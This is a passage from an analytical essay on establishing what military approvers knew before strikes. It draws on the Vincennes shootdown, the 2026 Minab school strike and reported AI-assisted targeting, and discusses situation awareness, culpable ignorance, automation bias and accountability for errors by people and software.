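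Investigators can also rebuild the event in a simulator. They would load the recorded radar tracks, the same software version and the crew's voice reports, including the mistaken shout. Then they would recruit approvers with similar training and experience, run each through the engagement, and freeze the simulation just before the point where the real approver consented. They would ask each one whether the track was climbing, whether it was inside the corridor and what it probably was.

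Suppose 30 approvers take part and 27 wrongly say that track 2207 is descending. The true error rate among such people is very likely between 74% and 97%, so a court applying the reasonable-commander test would have good evidence that competent people in that position usually make this mistake. If only three of the 30 made it, the real approver's mistake would look much less excusable.

The result depends on participants not knowing what happened. After a notorious attack, every approver in the navy will have heard about it, so the investigators would have to set the event in another sea, change the track number and mix it with other engagements, some of them with real attackers.

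American accident investigators faced this difficulty after Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009, when birds had disabled both engines. They had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Some of those who immediately turned back reached a runway. An attempt that turned back 35 seconds later, to allow time for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, failed. The simulator pilots knew what was coming, so their immediate turns were poor evidence of what the real crew could have done.

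A copy of the event also becomes less faithful as soon as a participant does something that didn't happen in the original. If one of the 30 asks the air-defence officer to read out the altitude, there is no recorded answer, so the investigators have to invent one. They can stop participants from changing anything, but then the participants are watching the engagement rather than running it, and may know more or less than they would if they were running it.

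Even a perfect copy shows only what people like the approver usually know. Three of the 30 knew that the track was climbing, and the real approver might have known it too.

### What one look at the altitude proves

Recordings are more useful when investigators combine them with a re-enactment. Suppose the eye tracker shows that the real approver looked at the altitude readout, and the investigator wants to know how likely it is that the approver knew the altitude. In a different re-enactment, with 100 approvers, eye trackers show who looked at the readout, and a freeze probe shows that half of the 100 know the altitude.

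| | Looked at the readout | Did not look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the altitude | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Did not know it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

So 90% of those who knew the altitude had looked, but so had 60% of those who did not know it. Of the 75 people who looked, 45 knew the altitude, which is 60%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

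P(knew | looked) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

Before seeing the eye-tracking record, the investigator could put the chance that the approver knew the altitude at 50%. The record raises that chance only to 60%, because people who don't know the altitude often look at it too.

Finding that the approver had *not* looked would be more informative. Only five of the 25 people who did not look knew the altitude, so the probability that the approver knew it would fall from 50% to 20%. An approver who did not look could still have heard the correct altitude from a colleague or guessed it.

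The starting figure matters as much as whether the approver looked. If the display were so confusing that only 20% of comparable approvers knew the altitude, and the two rates of looking stayed the same, a look would raise the probability that the approver knew it to just 27%. If 80% knew it, the same look would raise the probability to 86%. An investigator who has the eye-tracking record but has not run the re-enactment cannot tell which figure applies.

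Some recordings would be much stronger evidence. Suppose 30% of people who know the altitude say "climbing" aloud before deciding, and only 1% of those who don't know it do. Hearing the approver say it would raise the probability that they knew the altitude from 50% to about 97%. If the approver doesn't say it, the probability falls only to about 41%, because most people who know the altitude don't say it either.

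None of these percentages would settle a criminal case on its own. A 60% chance that the approver knew is not proof beyond reasonable doubt. The figure also applies to the real approver only if they resembled the people in the simulator, which is less likely the more unusual their training, health or watch was.

### The Vincennes: a tape and a crew that disagreed

The Vincennes shootdown is an unusually good test of these methods because Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare the ship's radar data with what the crew remembered.

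The tapes showed the airliner climbing and sending a civil code, and information from another American ship, the USS Sides, supported this. But the crew remembered it descending and sending a military code, and the officer who coordinated tactical information had called out falling altitudes as the aircraft came closer.

Fogarty explained the difference psychologically. He concluded that once the crew had heard about a military signal, the officer unconsciously distorted the information to fit an attack he already expected. He called this "scenario fulfillment" and also mentioned stress and fixation on the task.

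The explanation is plausible, since Liebhaber and Feher later saw air-defence personnel explain away cues that did not fit their first guess. But Fogarty had no measurement of what the officer thought. He had a recording of a climb and testimony about a descent, and he inferred a mental process that could explain the discrepancy.

Some later accounts instead blame a badly designed numbering system. The ship's system had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter, and the old number had passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Someone who asked about the old number could have received a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft, and so formed a false belief without anyone distorting information. Both explanations fit an airliner that climbs while a crew reports a dive, so investigators cannot choose between them from that mismatch alone. Knowing which track number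 an operator had selected when calling out each altitude would help.

The tapes are even weaker evidence of what Captain Rogers knew, because he was relying on other people's reports. Testimony was more useful, since several people described what he had been told. One officer had warned him that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and according to the official report, Rogers acknowledged the warning by raising his hand. So he had heard of the possibility, but the gesture doesn't show how likely he thought it was or whether he still had it in mind when he decided to fire.

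The investigation found that Rogers had acted properly on the information he had. Crowe argued that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, set aside a proposed letter of censure for the officer who had coordinated the ship's air defence. Knowing the outcome evidently does not always make reviewers harsher. These reviewers belonged to the same armed forces as the captain and had sent him into the Gulf.

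In a re-enactment, investigators could have tested the claim that the captain acted reasonably. They could have given other captains the same reports and displays, asked what they believed about the aircraft, and counted how many fired. If most had asked someone to check the altitude, the claim would have been harder to defend.

### Minab: an investigation nobody can read

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Earlier reports gave higher totals.

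The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A preliminary American inquiry found that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied on target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, a person familiar with the finding told WRTV (*Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*).

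This decision differed from the one about track 2207 because a building doesn't move, so nobody had to identify it in 90 seconds. If the database still listed the school as part of the base, everyone who relied on it could have had the same false belief, and a freeze probe before the launch would have shown that the whole team agreed. It would have been better to ask when someone had last checked what the building was used for.

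Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, as reported, its logs may show whose screen displayed a warning about this target and what that person did next. This would be important evidence, because someone who dismisses a warning knows at least that the information may be out of date. But people may barely notice a warning that appears on hundreds of targets, so investigators would also need to know how often people saw one and how often it turned out to matter. The person who dismissed the warning may also not be the one who approved the strike.

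The evidence about AI's role in the Minab strike has changed over the year. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and supports decisions, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons during the campaign, but this does not establish what Maven did at Minab. In an early legal analysis, Just Security wrote that investigators were reportedly considering human error, an AI-assisted targeting system or both, and that officials thought an AI error unlikely. By October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg had reported that the Pentagon, in unpublished findings, blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted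 Minab Strike* (2026).

David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't establish what the person knew. They might have examined the building and misjudged it, or accepted a recommendation without examining the building at all. "Overreliance on AI" could describe either an approver who trusted the software too much or an organisation that gave approvers no time to check the software's recommendations.

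Investigators have had the opportunity to ask those involved what they knew. The formal inquiry that began in March was to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* confirms that investigators interviewed service members, but it also relays CNN's report that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. The people interviewed had heard months of news about the school, which makes it very hard to recall accurately what they had believed before the strike.

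The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reports that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. No public account appears to identify who approved the strike, what was on their screen, or what they thought the building was.

A UN fact-finding mission reached its conclusion in September without that information. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that American officials did not reply to the mission's requests. The mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the US "acted wilfully", in the sense of recklessly, and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence".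 The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

The finding on verification needs little evidence of anyone's state of mind, since satellite images could show that the school had been separate for about a decade and that a careful check would have revealed it. Recklessness is harder to establish because it normally requires that somebody was aware of a risk and took it anyway. The mission attributed that state of mind to a country, which may be a fair judgement about how the armed forces as a whole managed their targets but doesn't establish that any particular approver suspected there were children in the building. The legal analysts at Lawfare urged investigators to ask whether individuals had acted recklessly enough to be guilty of a war crime. Answering that would require the interviews and logs that the Pentagon holds.

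### Is "lost situation awareness" an explanation?

If the Pentagon's report eventually concludes that the Minab approvers "lost situation awareness", the phrase might mean only that they attacked a school, even though it sounds like a finding about their state of mind.

In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), John Flach, a psychologist who studies how people work with machines, described a form of circular reasoning. An investigator infers from an operator's wrong action that the operator lost awareness, then uses the loss of awareness to explain the action. Flach accepted "situation awareness" as a name for a kind of problem that researchers should study, but objected to treating it as a cause.

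Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and accidents, went further in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They thought SA, like everyday notions such as complacency, replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into something a researcher can examine. Such an explanation is very hard to refute, since almost any accident involves somebody not knowing something important. Dekker has also argued that "loss of awareness" often describes only the difference between what the investigator knows now and what the operator knew then. This connects the circle to hindsight bias, because the investigator uses the outcome to identify the crucial fact, then faults the operator for not recognising it at the time.

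Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that SA is not just another name for performance. Researchers can compare what an operator believes with the true state of the world, whatever the operator goes on to do, so experiments can prove claims about SA wrong. They also pointed out that an operator with poor awareness may do well while everything is routine and get into trouble only when something unexpected happens, so performance doesn't always reflect awareness.

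Mica Endsley makes the same separation between knowing, deciding and the result, and defended her model against critics in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). Her approach also gives investigators something more specific to look for than a "loss" of situation awareness (SA). In 1996 she and Debra Jones sorted the SA errors in a set of aviation incident reports by level, and about three-quarters were failures of perception. They then asked why the person had missed the information. It might, for example, have been unavailable, hard to detect, or on a display that nobody checked, and these causes call for different remedies.

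When an approver in an experiment answers "descending" during a freeze, the researcher has evidence of a false belief before anyone knows whether the approver will fire. Reports written after an accident are weaker evidence of what someone knew. The incident reports that Jones and Endsley sorted came from people who already knew what had gone wrong, so sorting them into levels adds detail but does not make them independent of the outcome.

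If Navy investigators inferred the Gettysburg captain's "low situational awareness" only from his firing at his own side's aircraft, Flach's objection fully applies. But the crew's mistaken belief that the ship's identification system was working is a specific finding supported by evidence, and that belief would have been false even if the missiles had missed.

For track 2207, an investigator could write that the approver believed the aircraft was diving, got this belief from a crew member's shout, which is on the voice recording, and never looked at the readout. A critic could dispute each claim with evidence. Adding that the approver had "lost situation awareness" would give the critic nothing more to check.

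Some of Dekker's objection applies even then, because somebody has to decide which facts the approver should have known. A list written after the wreckage has been identified will include the altitude, the corridor and the late departure. It may leave out the small boats, the radio traffic and the other tracks that competed for the approver's attention. If the navy wrote its list of critical queries before the ship sailed, the investigator can use that list instead.

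## Does a low score excuse an approver, and does a high score make one answerable?

Suppose a perfect freeze probe recorded everything the approver believed about track 2207 just before they consented to the attack on it, and the missile then destroyed an airliner. The record still wouldn't settle who should answer for the deaths, because a person may be to blame for not knowing something, or may lack the power to act on what they know.

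### Blame for not knowing

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when it is the person's own fault. Holly Smith calls the earlier act that causes it a "benighting act". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John's benighting act in the treadmill case might be throwing away the instruction booklet unread. Blaming him for Mary's broken arm because he threw away the booklet is called tracing. Similarly, if the misinformed approver skipped the training on checking spoken reports against the display, an investigator could trace the false belief about a dive to that choice.

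But the approver may not have realised that skipping the training was wrong. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy use this kind of ignorance to argue for scepticism about blame. They say people can't simply decide what to believe, so a person is to blame for ignorance only because of something they did earlier. They are to blame for that earlier act only if they knew it was wrong, or if their ignorance of that was also their own fault. Blame must therefore trace back to something the person did while consciously believing that they shouldn't. If a senior officer had told the approver that the training was optional, there may be no such act, and the approver would be blameless. Zimmerman and Levy suspect that such acts are rare, and Rosen thinks it is very hard to tell whether one occurred. If the argument is right, much everyday blame is unjustified.

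Most philosophers reject this conclusion, but they disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Alexander Guerrero thinks a person can be culpable if they realise only that an act *might* be wrong, since people should hold back when they are unsure whether they are about to do serious harm. William FitzPatrick thinks ignorance can be culpable if it comes from vices such as laziness or overconfidence, even unrecognised ones, as long as others could reasonably expect the person to do better. Levy replies that we can't reasonably expect people to correct faults they cannot see.

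George Sher goes further and argues that a person may be to blame without any earlier fault. In his example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school, which normally takes a few minutes. A dispute at the school keeps her there for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She did nothing wrong by leaving it for a few minutes and bears it no ill will, but she still seems to be to blame. Sher argues that this is because she should have remembered the dog and was able to.

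His account suits approvers well, because knowing certain things about a target is part of their job. Critics object that nobody directly controls whether a thought comes to mind. The objection is weaker for an approver who doesn't know the altitude, because a person can choose to look at a readout.

If blame depends on what a person was able to know, an approver who scored 29 out of 29 on a test in the spring has shown that ability, and the score strengthens the case against them if they misread a track in November. An approver who did badly in the spring could reply that the navy knew they could not do the job and put them on watch anyway.

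### Wilful blindness, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers distinguish several kinds of fault short of full knowledge. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) applies them to people who act on a machine's choice of target. Wilfully blind people realise that something is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it so that they can later deny knowing. Reckless people see a risk and accept it. Negligent people take an unreasonable risk that they don't notice but a reasonable person would have. For negligence, the US Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care.

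Wilfully blind and reckless approvers have a doubt in mind when they press the button, but negligent approvers do not. An ordinary SA score may not show this difference, because a wilfully blind approver and a negligent one can get the same queries wrong. A confidence rating is more likely to show it.

### Five versions of one attack

In each version below, track 2207 is an airliner, the approver consents, and everyone aboard dies. The scores are for the six queries given earlier as an example of a freeze probe.

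| Approver | What happened | Score | What the approver thinks the track is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | Believed a shout about a dive and consented with 40 seconds left | 2 of 6 | A fighter, very sure |
| Overloaded | Had six tracks to judge in the same 90 seconds | 2 of 6 | A fighter, fairly sure |
| Evasive | Noticed a civil code and chose not to open the track's details | 2 of 6 | Probably an airliner |
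| Powerless | Read everything correctly, but could not stop the launch | 6 of 6 | An airliner, very sure |
| Callous | Read everything correctly and thought the attack acceptable | 6 of 6 | An airliner, very sure |

The hasty approver is answerable for not checking. The readout was in front of them and they had time to read it, so this looks like negligence. The score helps the defence against a charge of deliberately attacking civilians, because it shows that the mistake was honest. The evidence of carelessness comes from the clock and the screen recording. The crew member who shouted should also have to explain the basis for the report.

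The overloaded approver had only 15 seconds for each track and could not have learned enough, and nobody can fairly blame them for that. They may still have to explain why they consented. If they realised that they had barely looked at the track, Guerrero's principle would favour refusing, although refusing all six might have let a real attacker through. Responsibility lies mainly with whoever gave one person six decisions to make in 90 seconds. The most useful evidence, as in a re-enactment, would be other competent approvers' scores at the same pace.

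The evasive approver guessed that opening the details would mean having to refuse. Many people would find this almost as bad as firing with full knowledge, but the score is the same as the overloaded approver's. A navy that treated low scores as an excuse would reward people for not looking. Coco discusses Tim McFarland's proposal to treat wilful blindness as knowledge under the Rome Statute, but the International Criminal Court has never adopted it, and prosecutors might still be unable to prove an intention to attack civilians. A log could show that the details stayed closed but not why. An answer of "probably an airliner" would be much stronger evidence.

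How far the powerless approver is answerable depends on what a refusal would have done. If the weapon would have fired anyway when the time ran out, their consent changed nothing, and the people who designed and approved that arrangement are answerable. If a refusal would have stopped the launch but ended the approver's career, the approver is still answerable, along with the superiors who punish refusals. Under the Rome Statute, duress requires a threat of death or serious injury, and an order is no defence for someone who knows it is unlawful. A perfect score puts the powerless approver at particular risk of blame, because it shows that they knew what was happening but not whether they could act on it.

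The callous approver believes that any aircraft that ignores two warnings may be shot down. Zimmerman and Rosen hold that moral ignorance excuses in the same way as factual ignorance, so an approver who learned this rule from instructors and never had reason to doubt it might be blameless. Matthew Talbert and Elizabeth Harman disagree. They think blame depends on the attitude an act expresses, and someone who knowingly kills passengers as if their lives did not count has shown contempt for them, whatever they were taught. Criminal courts usually reach a similar result, because a mistake about the law rarely excuses. So for Talbert, the score supplies much of the evidence needed for blame. The instructors should also answer for what they taught.

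### Trusting the machine as a defence

The hasty approver relied on a shout, but an approver could make the same mistake by relying on the software's rating. Coco describes experiments in which people with a machine's help did better than people without it when the machine was right, and worse when it was wrong, even though they were free to ignore it. Researchers have found this automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and more reliable machines tend to produce more of it.

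Coco considers what would have followed if the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had hit a civilian aircraft. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the system's classification of the jet as an Iraqi missile. Like the hasty approver's belief in the shout, an honest mistake would usually rule out a conviction under the Rome Statute, although a very unreasonable mistake may be evidence that the operator is lying. Even a court that treated recklessness as enough for guilt would have trouble convicting, because an operator who fully trusts the machine does not knowingly take a risk. An approver who has doubts and fires anyway is therefore in more legal danger than one who never considered that the machine might be wrong.

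Negligence would cover some of these cases. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider making it a crime, or even creating an offence that requires no proof of fault, with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes. The best argument for this is that it might change how people behave. People seem to rely on machines more when they feel that the responsibility isn't theirs. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants showed less automation bias when they had to account for the accuracy of their decisions, though Coco notes that the evidence is disputed.

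One objection is that approvers do not choose this bias, and a navy may make it worse by buying software that is nearly always right. A negligence offence would also be hard to apply to a common bias, because an approver who makes the same mistake as most competent colleagues has not grossly deviated from reasonable care. An offence that required no proof of fault would avoid this problem, but it would punish overloaded approvers as readily as hasty ones.

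Training people to distrust the machine also has dangers. According to an analysis Coco cites, the Vincennes disaster happened partly because the crew trusted their computer too little.

### When nobody is criminally responsible

If the law excuses every honest mistake, an airliner can be destroyed without anyone being guilty of a crime. Critics of autonomous weapon systems (AWS) call this an accountability gap. Heller (2023), who defends such weapons, argues that the gap already exists, because a soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is a tank is not a war criminal. He thinks the gap matters only if machines make it larger, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

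Suppose that crews without software wrongly destroy ten airliners over some period, and courts convict someone in two of the cases. Crews with software wrongly destroy four over the same period, and courts convict nobody. Six fewer airliners are lost, and the number of unpunished attacks falls from eight to four. But the share of attacks that lead to a conviction falls from a fifth to zero, which leaves less pressure on anyone to prevent the remaining four.

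Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons because armed forces mostly use people and machines together, which makes their errors hard to separate. Bo draws on Jonathan Kwik's idea of a forced error, a human mistake that earlier features of the system made inevitable, even if the mistake directly causes the disaster. An overloaded approver's mistake is close to a forced error.

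Bo also doesn't accept that today's gap has to exist. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can believe someone else was at fault. The person who estimated casualties may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic figure, while the commander may feel entitled to trust the estimate. Bo worries that AI will add more layers of this kind. When she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an AI targeting system. She expects future cases to depend more on failures of supervision and on which risks people could have foreseen.

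Heller's reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), accepts that automation bias is real but points out that it does harm only when the machine is wrong. When the machine is right, the danger is a person who overrules it. Heller would require each state to show that a weapon follows the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would in the same kind of combat. This is a serious argument for a ship under attack, where wrongly refusing to fire could kill the crew. But the reply is about accuracy and does not return to the accountability gap. Even if the software saves lives overall, someone should have to explain why it recommended attacking this airliner and why nobody stopped the attack. Bo is right to demand that explanation from more people than the approver, but she does not say how courts should divide the blame among them.

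### Software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate", so that the "should have known" rule for commanders would cover the software's errors. Training the subordinate would mean designing and testing the software properly, and discipline would fall on the people responsible for the software. They would extend the idea of a commander to developers, procurement officers and operators, because each controls part of how the system works.

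They also propose treating software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and holding people who knowingly contribute to its unlawful attacks liable as accessories. They model this on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. The judges convicted him of knowingly contributing to the attack on the village of Bogoro, including by supplying weapons, without finding that he had carried it out himself.

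The best argument for the proposal comes from Israel's Lavender system. Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target and often checked only that the person was male, although the system was wrong in up to 10% of cases. Scharf and Bazzy argue that punishing only the analysts would leave in place the procedures that allowed this. Their approach would also give developers and commanders a reason to find out about a system's faults, and would not need a new treaty. They reject liability without fault because serious international crimes have traditionally required a guilty mind.

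Existing law may not extend that far. Coco explains that, on the usual view, a commander's subordinates must be human beings who have committed crimes, and that an alternative view has little support in practice. Software cannot have the guilty mind that a war crime requires. The rule used against Katanga also concerns a group of people with a common purpose, and a radar program has no purpose to share. Judges at the same court have excluded liability for merely accepting a risk, and Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Scharf and Bazzy concede that it is hard to show what a commander should have known about software that nobody can fully explain.

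Their broad definition of a commander could also hurt the approver. If operators count as commanders of the software, the hasty approver could be liable for its faults as well as for not reading the altitude. A court would need to consider how much control each person had. The navy's test records could help by showing which officials knew that crews misread the display.

### The moral crumple zone

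Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish adds that the operator can end up in this role by accident as well as by design.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so they had to judge it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.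 Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error". An Associated Press story reported that the operators had made it worse because they could not tell what was happening in the reactor. Today an investigator might say that they had low situation awareness. That would be true, but it could easily be used to blame people whose instruments had misled them.

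Operators in this position are sometimes at fault. Elish also mentions the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. American accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and did too little to keep them alert. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. She was careless, but Uber had given her a job that made carelessness likely. An approver who accepts the software's 200th recommendation without looking may be in much the same position.

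### One file, two stories

SA scores could protect approvers from this kind of blame. If a navy says that an approver failed to read a clear display, a defence lawyer could use the scores to show that most of the approver's colleagues misread the same display, and that the navy knew. The approver would no longer have to rely on their own memory of one stressful minute to prove that the job was impossible.

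The navy could also use the same programme to defend its conduct after an attack, by producing the approver's certificate and saying that a fully trained person had understood the situation and made the decision. The certificate would prove little about the attack itself, but it might persuade a journalist or a jury. The screen could require approvers to confirm the altitude and the corridor before consenting. These questions might save lives by making approvers check, but if answering them becomes routine clicking, they would mostly create a record that the approver was "aware".

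Once approvers' careers depend on their scores, they will train for the test. That is partly good, because an approver who has practised checking whether a track is climbing will probably check it on watch too. But if no query covers faulty identification equipment, approvers may stop thinking about it, and high scores will hide the gap. The navy would need to change the queries regularly and include faults that crews have not practised.

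Constant monitoring is harder to justify. Suppose a navy asks each approver two questions a week during quiet watches, or about 100 a year, and a good approver gets 95% right. Their file will contain about five mistakes, with only a 0.6% chance of containing none. If this approver later destroys an airliner, the navy can cite the five mistakes as evidence of carelessness or the 95 correct answers as evidence that the approver must have known better, and it could do the same with almost any approver's file.

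Monitoring may also change decisions. Coco notes that people in a strict military hierarchy may already be reluctant to contradict an expensive machine. If every disagreement with the software goes on file, agreeing becomes safer for approvers, because a mistake is easier to defend when the software made it too. Skitka's experiment suggests that accountability can make people more careful, but the navy would have to judge approvers on whether their decisions were right, including decisions to refuse.

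Much therefore depends on who controls the data. The navy will usually hold the test results and the ship's logs, and the manufacturer may hold the software. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since an attack, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time. Someone would have to preserve the version the approver used, and the prosecution and the defence would need access to it.

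Civil aviation has dealt with a similar problem. Under international rules, accident investigators aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and states restrict the release of cockpit voice recordings so that crews will speak openly. A navy could keep approvers' individual answers out of disciplinary cases and publish only the group results. Approvers would have less reason to hide their doubts, but the rule would also protect the evasive approver, whose answer of "probably an airliner" may be the best evidence of what they did, and the victims' families would have good reason to object. A court could decide case by case when to release such answers, provided that an independent body held the whole file and the navy could not choose which parts to disclose.
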